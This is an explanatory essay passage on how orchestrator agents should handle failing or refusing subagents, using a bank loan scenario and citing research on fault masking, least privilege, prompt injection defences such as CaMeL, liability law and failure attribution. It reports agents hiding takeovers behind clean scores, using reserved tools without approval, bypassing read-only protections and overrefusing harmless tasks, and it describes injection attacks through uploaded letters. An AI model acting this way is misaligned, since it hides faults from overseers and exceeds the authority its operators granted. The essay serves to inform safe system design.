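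Qwen3-14B answered 83 per cent of the problems correctly when it solved each one in a single call. Hidden compensation can therefore conceal unnecessary subagents as well as broken ones. If the bank's orchestrator can reliably redo the records search, for example, the bank may be paying for the same work twice. The experiment used a fixed sequence of stages and simple arithmetic, so it shows how a fault can disappear from the final score but not how an orchestrator would report the fault.

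In one small case from a commercial product, the user did notice the takeover. Kiraly_Gyula's post *Subagent delegation not working in Cursor IDE 3*, on the support forum of the coding editor Cursor, describes a manager agent that passed the 12 stages of a software project to specialised subagents. After an update, delegation stopped once the planning was done, and the main agent wrote all the code. Asked whether the fault prevented them from using Cursor, the user answered that Cursor still worked.

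According to the reply on the forum, the manager was itself a subagent. Cursor limited how subagents could start others, and their instructions discouraged it, so the manager did all the work itself. The reply said this limitation had existed for some time and had only now become more noticeable. The user remembered delegation working perfectly before the update, and it is unclear from the thread which account is right. Cursor later allowed two levels of delegation, but noted that delegation still depends on the prompt, so the model may occasionally do some of the work itself. No one in the thread said whether the code got worse, or whether other users had the same problem without noticing.

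*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a deployed system in much more detail. Wu runs a personal language-model assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated checks reported no problem. The incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70 per cent were eventually noticed by a person reading the assistant's output.

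In one incident, a component could not find a file because it was in none of the three places the component searched. The component switched to a fallback mode that did no filtering and stayed there for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. The tests had passed because they used the same wrong file locations.

This fallback was ordinary software, not an orchestrator taking over a subagent's work. Wu included only silent failures that had ended in a full investigation, so the figures cannot show how common such failures are. But the case shows that a fallback can remain hidden even when the system records it.

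Coding agents can build the same problem into the software they write. A "silent fallback" is code that substitutes a default value when something breaks, such as returning a risk of 3 per cent whenever the scoring tool does not respond. The code continues to hide failures when the program runs, long after the agent has finished. There seem to be no direct measurements of how often coding agents write such code.

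Two studies, neither specifically about fallbacks, suggest that hidden compensation could easily escape notice. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined security flaws in code that agents had repaired, and found that neither passing tests nor a language model's review was enough to catch them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,794 records of coding agents at work, and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

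### Don't engineers hide faults on purpose?

Much of modern computing depends on hiding failures from users, which engineers call fault masking. When a network loses a packet of data, the sender transmits it again, and a person watching a video doesn't need to know. A set of redundant disks keeps working after one of them fails. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator that handles a timeout without troubling the loan officer is doing its job well. An officer who received 20 failure notices with every 100 drafts would probably learn to skip them.

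But redundant disks are much safer when someone replaces the broken ones. Suppose two disks hold the same data, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. If nobody replaces a failed disk, the chance that both will fail within five years is about 5 per cent. If the technician gets an alert and replaces a failed disk within a day, the chance of losing the data falls below 0.01 per cent. Hiding the fault from the user is harmless here because the technician knows about it.

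An orchestrator could follow the same rule by hiding the fault from the user and reporting it to the operator (whoever maintains the system). The system in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* partly does this by keeping a record of its recoveries. Reporting to the operator answers the objection that hidden compensation leaves faults unrepaired. In the loan example, an operator with such records would see takeovers rise from 20 to 50 per cent and could repair the scoring tool before the bank changed the orchestrator.

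The officer's objection still applies unless the substitute is equivalent to the original. A retransmitted packet contains the same data as the lost one, and the receiver can check it for damage. Similarly, a second subagent that runs the bank's approved tool on the right records gives the officer what the draft promises. The orchestrator's own estimate or compliance review does not, so both the officer and the operator need to know about it.

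*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, adds two conditions for switching to a backup, which apply even when the user doesn't need to be told. The backup must not tend to fail when the original does, and the switch must not break a policy or repeat an action such as a payment.

Reporting to the operator also works only if somebody reads the report and acts on it, and even then the repair may fail. Nobody received a record of the fallback in Wu's component. On Flight 006, the plane's logbook showed that the same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days. After the first, mechanics inspected the engine, drained the fuel filter and checked a controller, but the problem came back.

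Alarms are only a partial solution. An alarm that sounds when the bank's success rate falls below 90 per cent would stay silent until the orchestrator stopped covering for the subagent, while one that sounds when takeovers exceed 30 per cent would go off as soon as the subagent got worse. Woods and Sarter warn that simple thresholds often trigger too early or too late, and that frequent false alarms distract people. They recommend feedback that gradually strengthens as the automation approaches its limits. A modest version would be a weekly chart of how often the orchestrator took over from each subagent and what share of the budget those takeovers used.

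In small systems, the user and the operator may be the same person. The user Kiraly_Gyula, for example, had designed the delegation that stopped working, and rewrote it after learning the cause. Hiding the takeover would have kept it from the only person who could redesign the setup.

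## When does taking over exceed the orchestrator's authority?

Reporting a takeover does not make it permissible. Suppose the payment subagent stops responding after the loan officer has approved a loan, and the orchestrator can reach the bank's payment system itself. The orchestrator sends the money and reports doing so. The applicant receives the right amount and the report is accurate, but the bank may never have allowed the orchestrator to make payments.

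An orchestrator can have the skill and tools to do a subagent's work but lack the authority, which comes from its principal, in this case the bank. A bank may divide the work for reasons unrelated to skill, such as to get an independent check, to give dangerous rights to as few agents as possible, or to keep certain material away from the orchestrator.

### Approving one's own work

Banks generally don't let the employee who prepares a large payment also approve it. Under this principle, called separation of duties, a mistake or a fraud has to get past at least two people.

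If the compliance subagent crashes and the orchestrator writes "no concerns found" itself, the orchestrator is approving its own work. The review would not be independent even if the orchestrator were more capable. If the orchestrator discloses this, the officer at least knows that no independent review took place, but the bank's requirement for one is still unmet.

The orchestrator can instead start a new reviewer, ask a human compliance officer or leave the line empty. It can also add its own observations, as long as it doesn't label them a compliance review.

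Even a reviewer that works is of little use if the orchestrator can overrule it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky subagent's advice or let it act in 72.0 per cent of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent.

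The researchers planted the risky subagent, so these figures do not measure how often orchestrators ignore sound objections in ordinary work. They still suggest that the bank should connect the compliance verdict directly to the payment system, so that a "no" blocks the loan whatever the orchestrator decides.

### Using rights that belong to another agent

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system holds only the rights it needs for its own work. The bank gives payment rights to the payment subagent alone, so that an error or an attack elsewhere cannot move money. An orchestrator that acquires those rights in order to take over removes this protection, even if it makes only the one correct payment. (Some products let developers restrict an orchestrator to coordination.)

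The same principle applies when agents delegate work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should hand down only the permissions the subtask requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a subagent that summarises text, which should not inherit the right to change it. The paper describes narrowing rights at each handoff as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

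However, this way of handing down rights creates a difficulty. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a security design in which an agent has only the rights that its role requires and that the agent above it also holds. The payment subagent can therefore make payments only if the orchestrator also holds payment rights, which seems to permit the orchestrator to take over.

But the bank may not want the orchestrator itself to use a right that it holds in order to pass on. The bank can remove the ambiguity by giving the right directly to the payment subagent, or by having the payment system check for the officer's approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fresh check before every privileged action, including after a retry or a handoff. It adds that an earlier agent's output does not prove authorisation, so the word "approved" in the orchestrator's notes would not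 be enough.

Governments have started to give similar advice. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance that identifies privilege escalation as a risk of AI agents, meaning that an agent gains rights it should not have. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the guidance recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems.

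*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take actions that are available to them but that the user has reserved. In one of its 600 office tasks, an agent drafts a referral letter and has access to the tool that faxes it, but may not use that tool without approval. Nobody attacks the system or tries to mislead it.

Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, averaged over five models, compared with 11.7 per cent for teams with a supervisor. The teams' rate rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervision to 19.8 per cent with three. Teams that lost track of the user's limits usually did so at the first handoff, when the lead agent rewrites the request as an assignment.

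This partly favours takeover, because the orchestrator still has the user's original request and the subagent may not. But the orchestrator may not know about limits that the bank wrote only into the payment subagent's instructions. Xu and colleagues did not test takeovers, so their results cannot show which effect is larger.

### Reading what a subagent was meant to keep away

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in a document the model will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, an applicant could upload an employer's letter containing a hidden instruction for AI systems to record a higher income.

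Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes information between them. In the loan example, this would work as follows:

1. The orchestrator, as the privileged model, asks for the employer's letter. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
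2. The orchestrator asks the quarantined subagent to find the income in $VAR1. The controller gives the subagent the text of the letter.
3. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2 and tells the orchestrator only that the step is complete.
4. The orchestrator tells the controller to put $VAR2 in the draft, without ever seeing the letter or the answer.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and show it to the privileged model.

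In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers identified a gap in this pattern. The hidden line cannot give the orchestrator new instructions, but it can still change the quarantined model's answer. If that model reads the applicant's account number from the letter, an attacker may be able to substitute another number, and the orchestrator will follow its otherwise correct plan and send the money to that account.

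The researchers' system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these tags against security rules before it calls a tool. A bank might allow payments only to accounts it has verified. The account number from the letter would fail that check, and the system could ask the officer. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, states that an injection can alter only the value of a variable.

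CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a team of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which every agent used CaMeL, and an attack still succeeded. The orchestrator had copied untrusted text into an assignment, and the next subagent treated the whole assignment as trusted instructions. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

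They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of tasks without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and in none with the separate channels. But on a benchmark of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent on its own lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. The loss was smaller for the strongest models.

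Part of the loss comes from the privileged model having to plan without seeing the data. This gives the orchestrator a reason to read the letter itself when a quarantined subagent fails, but doing so puts the attacker's text into the context of the model that has the tools, where it can influence every later step. The tags no longer help much, because the plan may follow the attacker's instructions.

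Newer models resist such attacks better. GPT-5.5, one of the five, resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show it would withstand stronger ones.

A safer response is to restart the quarantined subagent or ask a person to read the letter. If a subagent that has read the letter explains its failure in free text, that explanation can also carry the hidden line to the orchestrator. The subagent can avoid this by reporting a code from a fixed list, such as "file unreadable".

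Isolation can also protect privacy. Willison notes that the quarantined model could run on the user's own device, so the company hosting the privileged model never sees the private data. If a bank used this setup and a cloud-hosted orchestrator opened an applicant's records, the data would leave the bank, and reporting the access afterwards would not undo that.

### A breakdown or a refusal?

So far the subagents have mostly broken down. A subagent can also stop because a system denied it permission, or because it judged that it should not do the task. The payment step might stop in any of these ways:

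| What happens | What it tells the orchestrator | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system does not answer | Nothing about whether the bank should pay | Check whether the payment went through before trying again |
| The system replies "officer's approval missing" | A rule forbids the payment for now | Ask the officer |
| The subagent declines because the account is in another person's name | There may be a reason not to pay | Give the officer the reason |
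| The system replies "access denied" and nothing else | It could be a fault or a rule | Treat it as a refusal until someone responsible says otherwise |

Agents often treat the last case as a fault. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued real coding sessions with another model playing the user. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that the system reported as read-only. Depending on the model, agents tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, and they tended to describe the error as something to fix.

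The researchers then added a project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. Two of the three models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 sessions. Much of the problem was therefore that the agents did not know the restriction was deliberate. A bank can help by having its systems return "policy forbids this" instead of only "access denied", but for some models it will also need a block that the agent cannot remove.

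A refusal, unlike a breakdown, is a decision not to do the task. When an orchestrator with the necessary rights takes over after a timeout, it does work that was left unfinished, but after a refusal it would replace the subagent's decision with its own. The subagent may also have seen something the orchestrator has not, such as the mismatched name. If the orchestrator could take over whenever it disagreed, a refusal would stop only the payments the orchestrator already thought were wrong.

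Re-delegation can have the same effect. Suppose a compliance reviewer wrongly approves one in ten bad loans. If the orchestrator asks up to five reviewers, stopping when one approves, 41 per cent of bad loans will get through, assuming the reviewers' errors are independent (1 − 0.9⁵). Starting a second reviewer after the first crashes does not create this problem, because the first gave no verdict.

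*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents respond to a denial by stopping, passing on the notice and declining further action. An orchestrator need apply this standard only to the refused part, and can still finish the rest of the draft. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats denials as a normal part of operation. In one mode, the agent tells the user which access it lacked and asks for permission. In another, a language model can grant the permission automatically, which is convenient but gives an attacker another model to manipulate.

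### What if the refusal is a mistake?

Refusals can be wrong. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks, so the rate may be much lower in ordinary use. Permission systems can also block legitimate work. Xu and colleagues tested a safeguard that only allowed permissions to narrow as agents passed them on. It eliminated unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the tool calls that the work required, because agents passed on too few permissions.

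Even a correct refusal can harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor rightly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit and receives only an error message. A person in the same position could have negotiated with the agency, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

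Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should put the choice to the user before it causes an irreversible loss. It should tell the user what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what cannot be reversed. They accept the common view that a model should not authorise its own actions, and they do not conclude that the agent should overrule the monitor. Their argument strengthens the case for a prompt and useful report, but not for a takeover.

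A dual-model system that holds private notes may need to leave some details out of its refusal notices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an attacker who sees such a system's refused requests in full can learn about the notes. An attacker who sees only the name of the refused tool learns nothing about them. The loan officer may need the full request, but an outside party should not receive it.

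The orchestrator can settle some refusals itself. If a subagent declines because the assignment does not say which applicant it concerns, the orchestrator can resolve the objection by adding the name, then reassign the task. If a subagent refuses to add up an applicant's debts because it mistakes this for giving personal financial advice, the orchestrator can do the sum itself, as long as it already has permission to read the figures and no rule reserves the task for another agent. It should still record the refusal so that someone can correct the subagent's instructions.

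This reasoning does not apply to the payment or the compliance verdict. The orchestrator had no authority over either before the subagent refused, and the refusal does not give it any, however trivial the objection seems. If the same mistaken refusal keeps happening, the bank can change the rule for future cases.

### Do agents ask too little or too much?

An orchestrator that reports every refusal could overwhelm the officer. *Babysitting AI Agents*, the October 2026 study of Reddit posts, offers some evidence on whether users complain more about agents that ask too much or too little. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the 163,487 posts, which came from eight communities. These categories concern the limits of an agent's authority:

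| Reported failure | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|
| Acting outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Asking needlessly | 1.2% |
| Leaving the assigned role | 0.8% |
| Using too many subagents or giving them too many rights | 0.6% |

In one example of an agent leaving its role, the agent began rewriting a user's text when the user wanted only recommendations. Complaints that an agent failed to ask were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked needlessly.

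These reports show that such failures happen outside laboratories and that users object to them. They cannot show how often agents overstep, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. The percentages, including the 7.5 per cent for agents exceeding their scope, are shares of complaints rather than of tasks. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted file than an unnecessary question, and they cannot report an overstep they never noticed. Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home, and the language model that classified them missed about a third of the failures in a test sample.

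The complaint counts can be misleading. In the study's survey of 73 users, how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. For example, excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3 per cent of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 participants who rated it had encountered it. The survey's estimates are also rough, because between 14 and 17 people rated each type of failure.

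On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the survey's participants rated needless questions at 1.93 and bypassing security controls at 4.24.

In a smaller study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted to approve the agent's action when it was going to email a professor (4.65 out of 5). Having it check a graded assignment before submission carried higher stakes, but the students could verify the result themselves and did not react as strongly. Some regretted delegating a task even though they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do. A loan payment is more like the email than the assignment check, since it affects someone outside the conversation and is hard to undo.

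## Who is answerable for the outcome, and can the failure be traced?

Suppose the bank lends to an applicant whose real risk of default is 7 per cent, above its limit of 5, because the draft gave the risk as 3 per cent. When the bank discovers the mistake, it has three separate questions to answer:

- **Cause:** Which component produced the wrong figure? The scoring tool read last year's income, and the risk subagent passed on the result.
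- **Duty:** Which agent should have dealt with the problem? If the bank had told the orchestrator to compare the income figures, the orchestrator neglected that duty, even though the error began elsewhere.
- **Answerability:** Which person or organisation has to explain the mistake, put it right and perhaps pay for it? This is the bank, which may have a claim against the tool's supplier.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a classification of 41 failure modes that separates the first two questions by recording where each fault originates and which component has to repair it. It adds that the agent is sometimes not at fault. To allow for this, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses nine categories of failure, including agent, authority and environment, and lets a reviewer name contributing causes as well as the primary one. For example, if two source systems disagree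 about whether a parcel was shipped, the reviewer can leave the case contested instead of blaming the agent.

About three in every hundred borrowers with a true default risk of 3 per cent will default, so a default does not by itself show that anything failed. The bank has to establish that the score was wrong before it looks for who or what was at fault.

### Does delegating a task pass on the responsibility?

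Under the legal doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule usually doesn't cover independent contractors. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not vicariously liable for alleged assaults by a self-employed doctor during medical examinations that the bank had arranged.

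A non-delegable duty closes part of that gap. The person who owes it may hire a contractor to do the work, but remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council owed such a duty to a pupil who had suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The court limited the principle to certain relationships, typically those in which someone vulnerable depends on the defendant's protection, so it would not automatically cover a loan applicant.

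Neither doctrine was designed for software. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is a person, which a subagent is not. Non-delegable duty is the closer analogy because it is based on the bank's own duty.

Financial regulation is more direct about who is answerable. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm that buys computing services remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. A bank that rents its risk subagent from a supplier therefore can't satisfy the regulator by blaming the supplier, although its contract may let it recover some of its losses.

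### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that its operators can monitor it and identify risks. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The bank has to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

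The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank planning its logs should check the date in the text in force.

The logging duty is general and doesn't specifically require an entry for each handoff between agents or each takeover. But a log that recorded the orchestrator's estimate as the output of the bank's scoring tool would be of little use for monitoring either one. It could also mislead the applicant, since the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that harm them, and a bank can't explain a takeover it doesn't know about.

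Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, although banks must keep theirs with the records that financial services law requires. Six months would often be too short for a loan, because a borrower may default years after the decision.

### Signed reports and liability firebreaks

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, deals with longer chains of delegation. Suppose the bank's orchestrator uses a risk subagent, which uses another company's agent to read tax returns. The bank may have no contract with that company and no way to see its agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" when the person who gave the original instruction is too far from the agent that carries it out to audit that agent.

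The first proposed remedy is a signed report at each link. The risk subagent checks the document reader's work, writes a short summary of how well it did, signs the summary cryptographically and sends it to the orchestrator with its own result. The orchestrator then has to verify both the risk subagent's own work and whether it properly checked the document reader's. Each agent is responsible for the whole task it accepted, even if a subcontractor caused the failure. If the document reader causes a loss, the claim passes down the chain one contract at a time.

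A signature shows who issued a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. The risk subagent could sign "3 per cent" in good faith and still be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a trusted third party to certify that an agent can check others.

However, signatures could help expose a hidden takeover. If the bank accepts a risk score only with the risk subagent's signature, the orchestrator cannot substitute its own estimate unnoticed. This works only if the orchestrator has no access to the subagent's signing key.

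The second remedy is the liability firebreak, a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the human principal for renewed authority. An agent that accepts liability cannot pass any of it on, so it in effect insures the user against a subagent's failure. With a firebreak at the orchestrator, the bank would know before the loan went ahead whether anyone had accepted liability for the estimate.

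Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents post a financial bond before starting work. The client has a fixed period in which to dispute the result, and a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide the case. Mistakes discovered after that period still count against the agent's reputation, but the bond may no longer be available. This arrangement works badly for loans, because a wrong risk score may not be discovered for years.

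### Can an AI agent accept liability?

Under current law, an AI agent cannot be answerable for the outcome because it has no legal personality. It cannot own money, sign a contract in its own right or be a defendant in court. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody foresaw.

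In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also starts from agents' lack of legal personality. It proposes linking each agent to a human principal through cryptographic credentials that show who authorised the agent, for what and until when. The link is meant to stop an owner from disowning an agent after it has caused harm. It would be good evidence of who gave the authority, but a court would still have to decide what that person owes.

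The first branch of the firebreak, in which an agent "accepts" liability, therefore makes sense only as shorthand. Some company or insurer must already have agreed to pay for the agent's mistakes, and the agent is applying that agreement. If the supplier of the bank's orchestrator has agreed to cover losses of up to €50,000 per loan, the orchestrator can proceed within that limit. Without such an agreement, its only honest option is to halt and ask.

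Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, takes a different approach and divides responsibility by formula. Each agent's share depends on how much decision-making authority it received and how much it passed on. Let α₁ be the fraction of authority that the bank gives the orchestrator, and α₂ the fraction of this that the orchestrator gives the risk subagent. The shares are then:

- orchestrator: α₁(1 − α₂)
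- risk subagent: α₁α₂

If α₁ is 0.8 and α₂ is 0.5, each agent has a share of 0.4. Sun states that the agents' shares always add up to 1, but they add up to α₁, which is 0.8 here. The sensible correction is to leave the remaining 0.2 with the bank.

More seriously, the formula leaves no responsibility with an orchestrator that passes on all its authority (α₂ = 1), which is the excuse that Tomašev and colleagues rule out. The formula also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to share out, whereas the bank remains fully answerable to its regulator however many agents it uses. It might help an auditor decide which agent to examine first, but Sun has not yet tested it.

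### When the loan officer takes the blame

If the agents cannot be liable, the blame may fall on the nearest human. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains of agents could include human experts only to take the blame.

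The loan officer, whose name is on the approval, is an obvious person to hold answerable, but cannot check the score if the officer has five minutes for each draft and an analyst needs an hour to calculate it by hand. If the orchestrator's takeover is hidden, the officer does not even know that there is something to check. The approval may still make it look as though a person considered the risk and accepted it.

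Disclosure alone may not solve this. Suppose the draft says that the orchestrator estimated the risk without the bank's tool, but the officer has no analyst to consult and a manager who expects 60 decisions a day. The note then mainly lets the bank say it warned the officer. The officer is fairly answerable for accepting the estimate only if they have enough time to consider it and can choose an alternative, such as waiting for the tool, without being penalised.

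Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder when uncertainty is high, for example by requiring the officer to give a reason. They also warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking. A bank could require a reason only when an estimate has replaced a score.

### Which step caused the failure?

Researchers call the search for the agent and step behind a failure *failure attribution*. Most of them use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It starts from a failed run τ, in which one agent acts at each step, and works as follows:

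1. Choose a step *t* at which agent *i* made a mistake, and replace the mistake with a correct action.
2. Leave everything before step *t* unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the correction. The result is a modified run, τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾.
3. If the modified run succeeds, the mistake was decisive. With *Z* = 1 for failure and *Z* = 0 for success, the condition is *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.
4. If several mistakes pass this test, choose the earliest.

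In the loan example, the risk subagent returns a score of 3 per cent at step 3, the orchestrator accepts it at step 4, and the compliance reviewer approves the file at step 5. Correcting step 3 would have raised the score to 7 per cent and led to a refusal. Comparing the income figures at step 4 would also have prevented the failure, but step 3 came first, so the risk subagent is at fault under the definition.

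*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error and fails to, the failure is assigned to the step where that agent should have caught it. Under this rule, if the bank had told the orchestrator to check the income, the failure would be assigned to the orchestrator at step 4. The first rule is closer to identifying the cause and the second to identifying who neglected a duty, so two competent investigators could agree on the facts and still name different agents.

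Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the risk subagent used the wrong income and also overlooked a large debt, correcting only one mistake might still leave the score below 5 per cent. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most.

Omissions cause a different problem, because there may be no wrong action to replace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the first action that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs (11.1 per cent) contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. The runs involved single agents, but an orchestrator that never mentions a subagent's failure also commits an omission.

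### How well can software find that step?

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. When language models tried the same task, their best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

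Later methods have done better:

| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) | TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) | TraceElephant, with the option to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues (October 2026) | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
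| Liao and colleagues (October 2026) | Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Jin and colleagues (October 2026) | Who&When, hand-built system | not reported | 33.3% |
| Jin and colleagues (October 2026) | Who&When, automatically assembled systems | not reported | 45.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the TraceElephant tests, for example, the model was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy with complete records fell to 59.1 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1 per cent for identifying the step. A bank investigating a loan may not have a correct answer to give the model.

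Of the two October methods, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read the record, then uses that model's internal activations to train a smaller model that ranks the steps from most to least suspect.

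Jin and colleagues' method also found the right step in 91.4 per cent of cases on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other cases from the same benchmark. *CatchBench* (2026) explains that the failures in Who&When Pro come from errors its makers planted. Choosing a step at random is right 25.7 per cent of the time on Who&When Pro, but only 5.8 per cent on the hand-built system in Who&When. On TraceElephant's naturally occurring failures, Jin and colleagues' method found the right step in 27.0 per cent of cases for one system and 35.7 per cent for another. The TraceElephant figures are probably the better guide to an unfamiliar office system.

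A model can also name the right agent without understanding what went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, shown the whole record at once, named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 6.9 per cent. That system's runs involve fewer than six agents on average, so a model can often blame the right one for the wrong reason. An operator who acted on that answer might rewrite the right agent's instructions without fixing the fault.

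Some of the low scores may be due more to the labels than to the models. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepted its decision to write code. When the researchers asked language models several times, the range of answers matched the range of expert opinions well. The paper recommends ranking steps by how many experts blame them, which shows a developer where to start without assuming that only one step was at fault.

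High scores can be misleading too. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without reading the record. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on such a rule. By that standard, several published methods are clearly better on some benchmarks, but the methods they tested on runs where the agent had given up did not improve on the rule.

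*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes 32.4 per cent of failures in research, coding, web browsing and document search to the agents that carried out the subtasks, and a substantial majority to the orchestrator. The paper traces this mainly to orchestrators losing their overview of long tasks. Any such split depends on the rule for assigning blame. TraceElephant's rule, for example, can count a subagent's mistake as the orchestrator's failure to catch it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the subagent is at fault, and to examine the orchestrator's own work after a takeover at least as closely as the subagent's.

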